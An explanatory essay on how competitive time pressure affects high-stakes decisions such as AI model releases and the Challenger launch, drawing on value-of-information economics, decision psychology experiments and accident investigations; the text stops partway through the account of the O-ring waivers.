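# How Competitive Time Pressure Affects High-Stakes Technology Decisions

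## What does it mean for a race to shorten a decision?

Competitive time pressure is pressure to decide sooner because a rival may act first. It matters most in decisions such as whether to fly a spacecraft, certify an airliner, approve a vaccine or release a powerful AI model, which are hard to reverse and could hurt many people if they are wrong. Judging whether the technology is ready takes time for deliberation, which means gathering evidence, hearing objections and weighing options before committing. In a race, deliberating longer increases the risk that a rival will act first.

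Deadlines can come from emergencies, from an organization's own plans, or from competition. In an emergency, events limit the time available. A fire, for example, spreads whether or not anyone is competing to put it out. When a company's managers announce a launch date, they set the deadline themselves and can move it, usually with some embarrassment. Competitive pressure comes from another party's choices, and that party may be hurrying for the same reason. Unlike a fire or a virus, two rival firms could in principle agree to wait, though game theorists have long studied why rivals who would all prefer caution still hurry.

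Real cases often combine different kinds of time pressure. Vaccine makers in a pandemic face both an emergency and competition from each other, and a manager may pick a launch date because a competitor has just announced one. A rough way to tell the pressures apart is to ask whether the deadline would relax if the rival were gone. If it would not, the pressure was not competitive, however much people talked about the competition at the time.

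### What waiting costs and what it buys

People can err by deciding too soon or too late. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996), in *When time is money*, studied time pressure that can exist without a deadline, because each further day of delay means lost opportunities or a smaller payoff from even the best choice. Most races work this way. The cost of delay is what the decision-maker loses by waiting one more unit of time. The opposing consideration is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if a test or inquiry finishes before the decision.

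Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, compared the value of a quick and a slow chemical safety test. They imagined a chemical that reaches 350 million people, and a regulator who restricts it only once the evidence shows with some confidence that the risk is above a target. The quick test takes one year and estimates the chemical's toxicity to within a factor of 10,000. The slow test takes five years and estimates it to within a factor of 100. If both gave instant results, the slow test would be worth more, $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. But people are still exposed to the chemical during testing, and when the delay is included, the quick test is worth $28.9 billion and the slow one $23.1 billion. The total cost of delay is therefore about $2.6 billion for the quick test and $13.6 billion for the slow one.

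That result held when the regulator started out knowing almost nothing, with toxicity uncertain by a factor of ten million. When the starting range was a hundred times narrower, the quick test could narrow it little further, and the slow test was the better choice even though it took four years longer. So how quickly to decide depends partly on how much people already know.

The US Environmental Protection Agency then applied the framework to a real choice between a five-day animal study of gene activity and the traditional two-year rodent study. The EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* found that the five-day method was the better option in most of the scenarios considered. The agency was assessing its own new method, so the result calls for some caution, but the reasoning is sound. Tens of thousands of chemicals are in commerce, fewer than a quarter of them have traditional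 toxicity data, and spending years to be certain about a few leaves the rest unexamined. This case is evidence that longer testing is not always the responsible choice.

The EPA had no competitors, though. In its calculation, the losses from delay fell on the public, the same people the test protects. In a race, much of the loss from delay falls on the racer, in sales or prestige, and the public may lose very little by waiting.

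Irreversible decisions deserve longer deliberation because waiting lets the decision-maker learn more before committing. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farmland. The farm income is certain, but the forest's value is unknown because it might or might not hold useful genetic material. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of clearing the forest with that of keeping it for ever, and picks the larger. This leaves out a third option, which is to keep the forest for now, learn what is in it, and then choose. Waiting leaves both choices open, whereas clearing cannot be undone. Clearing today is therefore justified only if it is worth more than waiting, and waiting is worth more than permanent preservation whenever what the owner learns might change the decision.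 Economists call the gain from waiting, over the better of the two immediate commitments, the quasi-option value.

Irreversibility favours deliberation only when further study can resolve the ignorance and acting too early would do more permanent harm than waiting. Waiting can also do permanent damage, as the OECD chapter acknowledges for climate policy, where warming accumulates while governments study it. Competitors make a similar claim when they argue that a market or military lead, once lost, cannot be regained, and sometimes they are right. Which harm is larger has to be argued case by case.

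### One month of testing

Suppose a firm has a product with a 10% chance of a flaw that would do 100 units of harm. If the firm releases it today, the expected harm is 10 units. One more month of testing would find 80% of such flaws, which the firm could then fix at no cost. That would reduce the chance of a hidden flaw to 2% and the expected harm to 2 units, so the month is worth 8 units. If the delay costs 3 units, the firm gains 5 units by waiting.

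A second month that caught 80% of any flaws the first missed would be worth only 1.6. If the delay costs 3, the firm should skip the second month and release, even though some flaws will get through.

Now a rival prepares to sell a similar product, and the firm's cost of delay rises to 10. The month of testing is still worth 8, so the firm releases at once, which is the right choice for the firm. Whether it is also right for society depends on what makes up the 10. If 7 of those units are sales that would go to the rival, they only move from one firm to another, and the delay still costs society 3. Skipping the test then loses society 5 units of value, a loss that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

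If the firm again has no rival but bears only 30 of the 100 units of harm, with the rest falling on customers and bystanders, testing is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 to the firm. It then releases without testing even at a delay cost of 3, although the month of testing would be worth 8 to everyone combined.

Both changes fit in one line. Write $p$ for the chance of a flaw, $d$ for the share of flaws that the test finds, $H$ for the harm, $s$ for the share of the harm that the firm bears and $c$ for its cost of delay. The firm tests when

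$$p \, d \, H \, s > c.$$

At a delay cost of 3, the firm tests only if it bears more than three eighths of the harm. At a delay cost of 10, it does not test even if it bears all the harm. Making firms pay for the damage they cause is the standard remedy for carelessness, but it can fail when a race makes delay costly enough.

The figure of 100 is also based on the assumption that nobody can stop the harm once it begins. If the firm could detect the problem and recall the product after only 20 units of damage, releasing it untested would carry an expected harm of 2, and the month of testing would be worth 1.6. Releasing the product and monitoring it closely would then be the better plan, as it is for much ordinary software. This conclusion depends heavily on whether the recall would work.

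The calculation simplifies the real decision in at least two ways. The 10% and the 80% are guesses, and a hurried firm has a motive to choose numbers that justify hurrying. The calculation also leaves out how rivals react. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where one party's experiment may change what its competitors do. A rival that hears about the extra month might speed up to exploit it, or might take an extra month itself, so a firm's estimate of what it would lose by waiting depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

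### Three meanings of "a worse decision"

When people say a race led to a worse decision, they may mean that the decision-makers gathered less evidence. In the example, the firm skips the month of testing, so it lacks the test result even though its reasoning may be faultless.

Shortening a decision can also mean that people judge the same evidence less well. If the firm keeps its month of testing but hurried engineers dismiss some real failures as flukes, the month might catch 50% of flaws instead of 80%. It would then be worth 5 units instead of 8, even though the schedule would show every test completed. Faster decisions tend to contain more errors, all else equal, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Laboratory experiments on time pressure mostly test for this kind of decline in judgment.

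Or the choice may suit the decider but harm others, as when the firm bears 30 units out of 100. This can happen even when the evidence is ample and the judgment excellent. More deliberation would not help, since the firm would only calculate its 2.4 more precisely.

These problems need different remedies. A required test supplies missing evidence, but it does little to help a tired reviewer and nothing to change a firm's incentives if they still favor the wrong decision after the test is done.

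A disaster alone is weaker evidence than it seems that a decision was wrongly rushed. In the example, 90 of every 100 untested releases turn out fine, and 2 in 100 go badly even after the month of testing, so investigators can learn little about the quality of a choice from a single outcome. Better evidence dates from before the outcome. Investigators can look for objections that the decision-makers heard and never answered, or for an available test that would probably have caught the flaw and whose drawbacks were smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent. They can also check whether waiting would really have meant losing ground, because a feared rival may turn out to have been a year behind.

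Attributing a shortened decision to competition in particular also requires a comparison with how much evidence the same organisation, or a similar one, asked for when no rival was close. Single cases rarely provide that comparison.

### How an AI model gets built and released

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer first trains a very large neural network to predict text and other data, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then uses feedback from people and automated graders to train the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. The developer's executives decide how big a training run to pay for and when to start it.

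The next step is safety evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves before it is used or released. Company staff run most of them, sometimes with outside help. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model goes through repeatable tests for signs that it has reached a new tier of danger, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Staff weigh the scores together with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. If the remaining risk is higher than the company accepts, the company does not release the model until better safeguards reduce the risk. Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI has also treated some models as past a danger threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it. This puts the burden of proof on those who say that the model is safe.

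A developer can release a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a developer that can give a model to defenders of computer systems before everyone else gets it. Defenders need more time than attackers because they must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release. In the paper's analysis, the developer sets the length of the head start by weighing the benefit to defenders against what it loses by waiting, and some head start is better than either immediate release to everyone or no release at all. The capability estimates behind that result came from a panel of language models, so the finding that some head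 start helps is more believable than any exact length. The testing example leaves out this benefit of delay, which can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from it, because other people use the time to prepare.

Company leaders make the final decision to release a system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the leadership can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, a rival developer, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires approval from the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. So when leaders decide whether testing is sufficient, their company pays for any delay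 but would bear only part of the harm from a serious failure.

Governments have some say. Such company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since August 2026, the European Commission can demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Elsewhere, outside testing can depend on the developer's consent. Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK government's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Even with the European powers, Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, no rule compels a developer to disclose its choice of when to stop testing as a decision in its own right.

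## What does less time do to people's judgment?

Deciding when to stop testing means judging how much evidence is enough. Psychologists have studied that judgment since the late nineteenth century, mostly with questions people can answer in a second or two. In a common version, dots move on a screen, most at random and a few together to the left or right, and the viewer has to say which way the few are moving. Looking for longer makes the answer more reliable, because the random movements tend to cancel out. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the same pattern in insects, rodents and primates.

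In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026), most of the 32 rats were right more often when they waited longer to answer. The rats watched lights flash on their left and right, with three quarters of the flashes on the side that held a reward, and could answer whenever they liked. Over more than 514,000 trials, they typically answered after about a second and were right 76% of the time.

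### How much evidence is enough

The standard account of such choices is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running score that starts at zero. Evidence for one answer raises the score, evidence for the other lowers it, and the person answers when the score reaches an upper or lower threshold. Because the evidence is noisy, the score sometimes reaches the wrong threshold first.

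Three quantities determine what happens. The drift rate $v$ is the average speed at which the score moves towards the correct answer, so it is high when the evidence is clear. The noise $s$ measures how much the score jumps about, and $a$ is the distance from the starting point to either threshold. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give formulas equivalent to these:

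$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right).$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the value in brackets grows. With $v = s = 1$ and a threshold of 1, a person is right about 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 units and the accuracy to 73%. Raising it to 2 increases the accuracy to 98% and the average time to 1.93 units.

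Which threshold is best depends on what errors and time cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Mean time | Total cost if a unit of time costs 1 | Total cost if a unit of time costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 2.1 | 9.8 |

When the penalty for delay is small, a threshold of 1 is the best of these. When the penalty rises to 5, the best is 0.5, and a person who chooses it makes more than twice as many errors while responding sensibly to the penalty. The firm that skipped its month of testing was in the same position. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues prove that a best compromise between speed and accuracy always exists for several reasonable goals, such as earning the most correct answers per minute. So a rise in errors under pressure doesn't by itself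 show that anyone's judgment has got worse.

Hurrying harms accuracy much more when the evidence is unclear. If weaker evidence halves the drift rate, the same accuracy takes four times as long to reach, so reaching 88% takes about 3.05 units of time instead of 0.76. Tests for rare failures give roughly this kind of evidence, because most runs look the same whether or not the flaw is there.

A fixed deadline also reduces accuracy, even when the average decision time stays the same. The formulas above describe someone who can stop early when the evidence becomes clear quickly and continue when it doesn't. With an average time of 0.76 units, that person is right 88% of the time. If an experimenter instead requires an answer at exactly 0.76 units, Bogacz and colleagues' formula for that case gives an accuracy of about 81%. A launch date that applies regardless of how the tests are going removes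 the advantage of flexible timing.

There is some evidence that hurried people mainly lower the threshold. In *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing* (2025), people listened to plausible and implausible sentences and were told to favor either speed or accuracy. In the model that best fitted their answers, the instruction to be fast lowered the threshold, while implausible sentences slowed the drift. This suggests that hurried people settled for less evidence but took it in about as well as before.

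Krajbich (2026) reports in *The Drift Diffusion Model* that the model accounts well for choices in perception, memory and preference, but that researchers understand much less about how it extends to choices among more than two options. They also still disagree about whether the threshold stays constant during a decision or falls as time passes.

### What people leave out

A hurried person choosing among several options, with several facts about each, can change how they choose as well as stop early. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) begins with a computer simulation comparing ten ways of choosing. The most thorough rule scored every option on every attribute, weighted each score by the attribute's importance, and added up each option's weighted scores. A shortcut called elimination by aspects started with the most important attribute, discarded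 every option that fell below a cutoff, and then moved to the next attribute.

With unlimited time, the thorough rule scored 1 by definition, on a scale where random choice scored 0. When the simulation allowed only 50 mental operations, the thorough rule's score fell to about 0.2 in one kind of problem, while elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. The thorough rule tended to run out of time before it had looked at every option, and looking at all the options quickly usually worked better than examining a few carefully.

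The researchers then tested real people. Sixteen Duke University undergraduates each worked through 40 problems, choosing each time among four gambles with prizes of up to $9.99. Students had to move the mouse over a box to see a payoff or probability, which let the computer record what they looked at and for how long. On half the problems, they had 15 seconds to search.

Under time pressure, students opened an average of 16.7 boxes instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent 40% of their time on the most likely outcome, compared with 37% without the pressure. They also shifted slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time, as in elimination by aspects, but this shift just missed statistical significance.

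Ten other students had 25 seconds. They too worked faster, and they may have filtered the information a little, but they did not change their method. Payne and colleagues suggested that as pressure grows, people first speed up, then ignore less important information, and only then switch to a simpler way of choosing. This conjecture is sensible, but it depends on comparing two small experiments.

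The 15-second limit lowered the quality of the students' choices from 0.62 to 0.48, where 1 means always picking the gamble with the highest average payoff. Nearly all of that loss came in the first half of the session. By the last 20 problems, the students were choosing about as well with the limit as without it. So people can adapt to time pressure quickly when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, but someone deciding whether a new aircraft is safe is rarely in that position.

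People can also decide too slowly. In *When time is money*, the payoff shrank the longer people took to decide, and those told to aim for accuracy did worse on average than those told to save effort.

Hurry can make people less likely to help a stranger. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 theology students one by one to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help, compared with ten of the 22 who were just on time and one of the ten who were late. Half of the students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. The groups were small, so the exact rates are unreliable. It is also unclear whether the late students failed to notice the man, and some may have noticed him but felt torn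 because other people were waiting for them.

### Working out what others will do

People in a race have to predict what their rivals will do, and time pressure can make that harder too. *Time is money* (Kocher and Sutter, 2006) used a game in which each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, commonly two thirds. If everyone picks at random between 0 and 100, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. But if the other players work that out, the best choice is 22, and so on down to zero. So doing well depends on guessing how far the others will follow this reasoning.

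Players with 15 seconds per decision earned less than players with ample time, and their choices approached the game's equilibrium more slowly. The two groups made similar choices in the first round, so the short limit seems to have mainly hurt players' learning from one round to the next.

Kocher and Sutter also tried paying hurried players more for answering sooner. These players decided much faster, and their decisions were no worse. Decision Science News' *Time is Money* quotes the researchers as suspecting that the extra money made people concentrate harder. Rewards for speed therefore don't always make people careless, though it is easier to concentrate for a few rounds of a game than for a year of engineering.

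In some settings, people get better results when they think less. In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) asked people to forecast prices in an artificial market where their forecasts moved the price. With plenty of time, participants assumed recent trends would continue, which fed bubbles. Under high time pressure, they used simpler forecasting rules, and prices stayed closer to the asset's real value.

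### Does hurry make people reckless?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) had 176 students in Amsterdam choose between gambles and sure amounts, with either 4 seconds or a minute for each choice. When only gains were at stake, time pressure made no difference, and both groups chose the sure amount a little more than 70% of the time. With losses, the hurried students were more cautious, choosing the certain loss 60% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had a minute.

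When a choice mixed gains and losses, hurried students paid more attention to whether they would come out ahead. They were more likely to reject a gamble with one conspicuous loss, even when its average payoff was higher. But when both options were bad, they more often chose the one with a small chance of a gain, even though it was worse on average. In one such pair, the better option was a loss of either €14 or €5, with an average loss of €8.60. The other was an 80% chance of losing €14 and a 20% chance of winning €4, with an average loss of €10.40.

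Showing students each gamble's average payoff weakened both tendencies by about 12 percentage points and helped both hurried and unhurried students. The journal version of *Tempus Fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) added a second experiment and reported the same overall pattern.

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite for losses, with people gambling more when hurried. In four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria, some participants had to answer within 7 seconds and others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried group gambled on 53% of the choices about losses, compared with 46% for the delayed group.

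Part of the conflict comes from what each team compared. Kocher and colleagues compared hurried people with people who were free to take their time, while Kirchler and colleagues mostly compared them with people who had to wait. In one of the Austrian experiments, which also included a group with no time rule, the compulsory wait changed how often people gambled when facing losses, but the time limit made almost no difference. The group with no time rule gambled on about 45% of choices, almost exactly as often as the hurried group, while the group that had to wait gambled on only 40%.

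Kirchler and colleagues also point out that a 4-second limit leaves more room for mistakes. Mistakes alone can't explain the Amsterdam result for losses, because random answers would pull the share of safe choices towards 50%, and it rose past that to 60%. These experiments don't yet firmly establish whether time pressure makes people take more risks or fewer. The compulsory pause finding is interesting for anyone who designs approval procedures, but it comes from an experiment where people waited 20 seconds and only a few euros were at stake.

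Research on cooperation shows that a result about time pressure can mislead when it leaves out people who missed the time limit. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported that people gave more money to a common pot when they had to decide quickly, and concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate. The *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated one of the studies in 21 laboratories. Among participants who kept to the time rules, the hurried group again gave more, by about 10 percentage points. But two thirds of the hurried participants had missed the 10-second limit. With everyone included, the hurried group gave less, by under half a percentage point.

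The larger figure came from comparing different kinds of people. Those who hesitate or need longer to understand the game drop out of the fast group but stay in the slow one, so the people left in the fast group may have been more generous to begin with. A later meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues (2020), *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, found that support for intuitive cooperation came mainly from experiments that manipulated people's emotions, and little came from those that limited time. The gambling experiments are less exposed to the dropout problem because Kirchler and colleagues' hurried participants missed the deadline for only about 2% to 6% of their answers.

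### When a rival is involved

Most of these experiments put people under time pressure, but people in a race also face pressure from opponents. In *Towards a Competitive Arousal Model of Decision-Making*, Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) studied both pressures in auctions, including a sale of painted fiberglass cows that had been displayed on Chicago's streets. Using bidding records, surveys and a laboratory experiment, they found that bidders often exceeded limits they had set for themselves. They proposed that rivalry, time pressure, an audience and the prospect of being first all raise people's arousal, which then impairs their judgment.

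High bids alone would be weak evidence of a desire to win, since bidders can learn during an auction that an object is worth more than they thought. In *The Desire to Win*, Malhotra (2010) tried to isolate this motive by asking online bidders how much they wanted to win even if winning was costly and brought them no advantage. The desire was strongest when bidders faced few rivals and had little time left.

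A field experiment varied the emails that told bidders they had been outbid. A message that appealed to the desire to win brought more bids than a neutral one, but only when bidders faced both close rivalry and time pressure. A laboratory study linked the same desire to overbidding.

This matters for races because it distinguishes the effect of a rival from that of an ordinary deadline. Someone who badly wants to beat a particular competitor will act as if delay were more harmful than it is, and may skip a test that was worth doing even if only the firm's own interests counted. It is less clear whether the effect holds in a company, where several people have to agree and the contest lasts for years, because an online auction ends in minutes and the bidder answers to nobody.

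### Groups under pressure

A group member can notice what another has missed, but this protects the group's judgment only if the group spends time on what that member noticed. In *The Effects of Time Scarcity and Time Abundance on Group Performance*, Karau and Kelly (1992) gave groups of three too little, about enough or more than enough time for a task. They argued that when time is short, members concentrate on whatever seems most necessary for finishing. This removes distractions on a simple task, but when only one person knows the decisive fact, or the first plan is wrong, it also removes the discussion that would have revealed the problem.

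*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) draws on earlier research to propose that people, groups and organizations under threat take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on what they already know how to do. Firmly applying a familiar response may help when the threat resembles an old one, but in a new situation the organization may repeat a response that no longer fits, after cutting itself off from the people who could have pointed out the mismatch.

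*Group Decision Making under Threat* (Gladstein and Reilly, 1985) tested this thesis directly on groups playing a management game and supported half of it. Threatened groups used less information, but control did not shift to fewer members. The claim that groups under threat use less information is therefore better supported, at least for small groups. It is also more worrying for safety, because a group that stops asking for information may not find out that it needed more.

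### Why some experts can decide fast

Experienced firefighters can make good decisions under time pressure. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986) reports interviews about difficult incidents with 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience. The commanders rarely described comparing options. They recognized the fire as a familiar kind, which brought a course of action to mind. They then imagined carrying it out, and if they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or moved to the next one that occurred to them. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

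Chess offers a better test of decision quality than interviews, which can only describe how experts think they decide, because strong players can judge each move. *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) compared games at normal tournament speed with blitz games, which allow only a few seconds per move. Blitz lowered the quality of weaker players' moves more than masters'. The masters could see a good move almost at once, so they needed the extra time less.

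Only a handful of players took part, and later work makes the result look less dramatic. *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (Chabris and Hearst, 2003) used a computer to check grandmasters' games for errors and found more in rapid games than in slow ones, so even the best players in the world benefit from time to check their moves.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts' quick judgments deserve trust only if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A chess master has played thousands of games and soon found out which moves lost, and a fire commander often sees within minutes whether the water is working.

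A person who approves a new kind of aircraft or AI model may do so only a few times in a career, and a flaw might take years to appear. They can also learn the wrong lesson from the results they do see. In the testing example, a release without testing had a 10% chance of serious harm, so a manager who skips the test five times has a 59% chance of seeing no serious harm. That manager will have experience and probably confidence, but little reason to trust a quick sense that the next release is safe. Engineers on such systems can still be experts in the parts of the job they repeat often, such as reading a familiar kind of test result.

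### From seconds to months

Many of the experiments above gave people seconds to make each choice, with a few dollars at stake. A company deciding whether to release a product has weeks or months, along with specialists and computers, so the size of a laboratory effect is not a reliable estimate of the effect on such a decision. The gambling results in particular are a poor guide to how a board will treat risk, because they change with the length of a pause.

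The threshold is different because its logic isn't specific to human brains. Statisticians worked out the rule during the Second World War to decide when to stop collecting samples, and psychologists borrowed it later. With some changes, it also applies to an organization's testing program. A person watching dots gets a steady stream of free evidence, whereas an organization has to choose its tests and pay for them, and one test may take months and deliver its evidence all at once. In an organization, the people who gather the evidence also often don't decide how much is enough.

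Organizations may also plausibly follow a sequence like the one Payne and colleagues found. An organization that falls behind might first work longer hours, then drop the checks that seem least important, and finally change how it approves things. No laboratory experiment establishes that organizations do this. There is also a serious difference between the two cases. The students could see on the screen which outcome was most likely, so they knew what they could safely ignore. Engineers with a new machine have to guess which checks matter, and they may drop the one that would have shown that their guess was wrong.

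Even after years of work on a project, the final debate about whether to go ahead may take place in one meeting, among tired people with a schedule to meet. Managers and engineers held a teleconference the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's flight to debate whether to launch. The research on small groups applies more closely to a meeting like that than to the years of engineering before it.

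## How did the launch schedule affect the decision to fly Challenger?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals had failed to hold back burning gas. The evening before the launch, engineers had warned that the seals might not work in the cold.

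NASA had by then promised many more flights than it could deliver, partly to attract customers who could choose a European rocket instead. Researchers agree that this schedule strained the agency, but they disagree about whether it explains why managers overrode the warning.

### The joint

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built their motors in Utah under contract to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each motor consisted of steel segments, which workers stacked by fitting the rim of one into a groove in the next. Two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around each joint, and putty on the inside shielded them from the flame. At ignition, gas pressure was meant to push the first ring into the gap and seal it in a fraction of a second, with the second ring as a backup.

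The designers expected the pressure to squeeze the joint shut. When Thiokol tested a case with high-pressure water in 1977, the joint bent open instead, and later tests showed that the second ring could lose contact with the metal. The Rogers Commission found that engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable in a series of memos, while Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered much. In December 1982, NASA officially stopped counting on the second ring as a backup. Three months later, less than a week before the shuttle's sixth flight, it waived its rule requiring one. Many managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

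Cold makes rubber slow to spring back, so a cold ring may not stay in contact with the metal as the joint opens. In Thiokol's bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact throughout. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

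### A schedule NASA could not keep

NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a cheap and routine way into space, and it never came close to the number of flights that this required. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) compared the agency's plans with its results:

| Fiscal year | Flights forecast in 1976 | Flights planned in August 1983 | Flights made |
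|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 1985 | 58 | 12 | 8 |

The shuttle flew nine times in calendar year 1985. NASA scheduled 15 flights for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990.

More flights were attractive mostly because they lowered the average cost of each one. The program had fixed costs of about $1.2 billion a year, and each flight added about $60 million, so a flight would average $193 million at nine flights a year and $110 million at 24. The committee pointed out that this was a misleading way to save money, since the total cost still rises with every launch, from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion in this example. But NASA had promised its customers a low price per flight, and flying more often was the way to achieve it.

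The launch schedule strained crew training. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's two simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and that crews were starting simulator training closer and closer to launch. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that somebody would soon have had to postpone a flight because its crew was not ready. Challenger's crew started training about three weeks late and had one 70-hour week.

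Ground crews were tired too. Overtime among the contractor's staff at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida rose from 5.3% in April 1984 to 13.9% in January 1986, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology. One team leader worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in the four weeks around the accident. On 6 January, operators eleven hours into their third consecutive night shift accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank minutes before its planned launch. The countdown stopped with 31 seconds to go, and Columbia might not have reached orbit if it had continued.

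Shorter gaps between flights also meant that NASA learned less from each one. It held the formal readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while Columbia was still in space. Four days later, inspectors finished examining Columbia's boosters and found new damage to the O-rings. Columbia's flight provided some of the best evidence available about the next launch, but the schedule left no time to use it.

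The clearest case of NASA putting schedule ahead of safety involved a different rocket, the Centaur. NASA planned to carry two Centaur boosters into orbit in May 1986 to send spacecraft towards Jupiter. The deadline came from the positions of the planets rather than from a competitor, and missing it would have meant waiting about a year for them to line up again. NASA had approved safety improvements for a later military version of the Centaur but, because of the rush, left them off the first two. After Challenger, it allotted more than $75 million to add them.

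### How much of the pressure came from competition?

NASA had a commercial rival in Europe's Ariane rocket, which had started to win satellite customers, and it cut its prices to keep customers on the shuttle. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put the early price of launching one common class of satellite at $15 million on the shuttle, $30 million on Ariane and $25 million on the American Delta rocket. In August 1985, The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success* reported that Ariane was taking business NASA had hoped to get. NASA was about to charge $71 million for a full cargo bay on a flight that cost around $200 million.

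Congress and the White House wanted the shuttle to launch most of the non-communist world's satellites at an internationally competitive cost. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which had approved NASA's budgets for years, admitted that it had helped create the pressure on the launch schedule. It concluded that trying to turn NASA from a research agency into something like a competitive business had shifted priorities from safety towards productivity. This finding deserves some weight because a committee has little reason to blame itself without cause.

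The schedule would probably have relaxed only a little if Ariane had disappeared. NASA forecast 49 flights a year in 1976, three years before the first Ariane flew, because it needed to spread its fixed costs. Ariane made the promised flight rate harder to abandon, because a higher price or a longer wait would now have sent customers to Europe.

There is even less evidence that competition influenced the decision to launch Challenger. The main cargo was a tracking satellite for NASA's own use, and the testimony contains no sign that anyone mentioned Ariane that evening. The Rogers Commission questioned all the key participants under oath and found no evidence of outside pressure to launch, despite rumors that the White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address.

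The most direct competitive pressure on the decision may have come from another maker of rocket motors. In July 1985, Boisjoly had warned his superiors that NASA might give Thiokol's contract to a rival if the company did not fix the seals soon. That risk gave Thiokol a reason to take the problem seriously. But on the night before the launch, when NASA plainly disliked Thiokol's advice not to launch, fear of losing the contract could have led the company to play the problem down.

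### Six waivers in a row

The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Thiokol calculated that such a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and its laboratory tests showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. That left a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Each time, the engineers and managers could show that the damage was within limits, but they had set those limits after seeing the damage.

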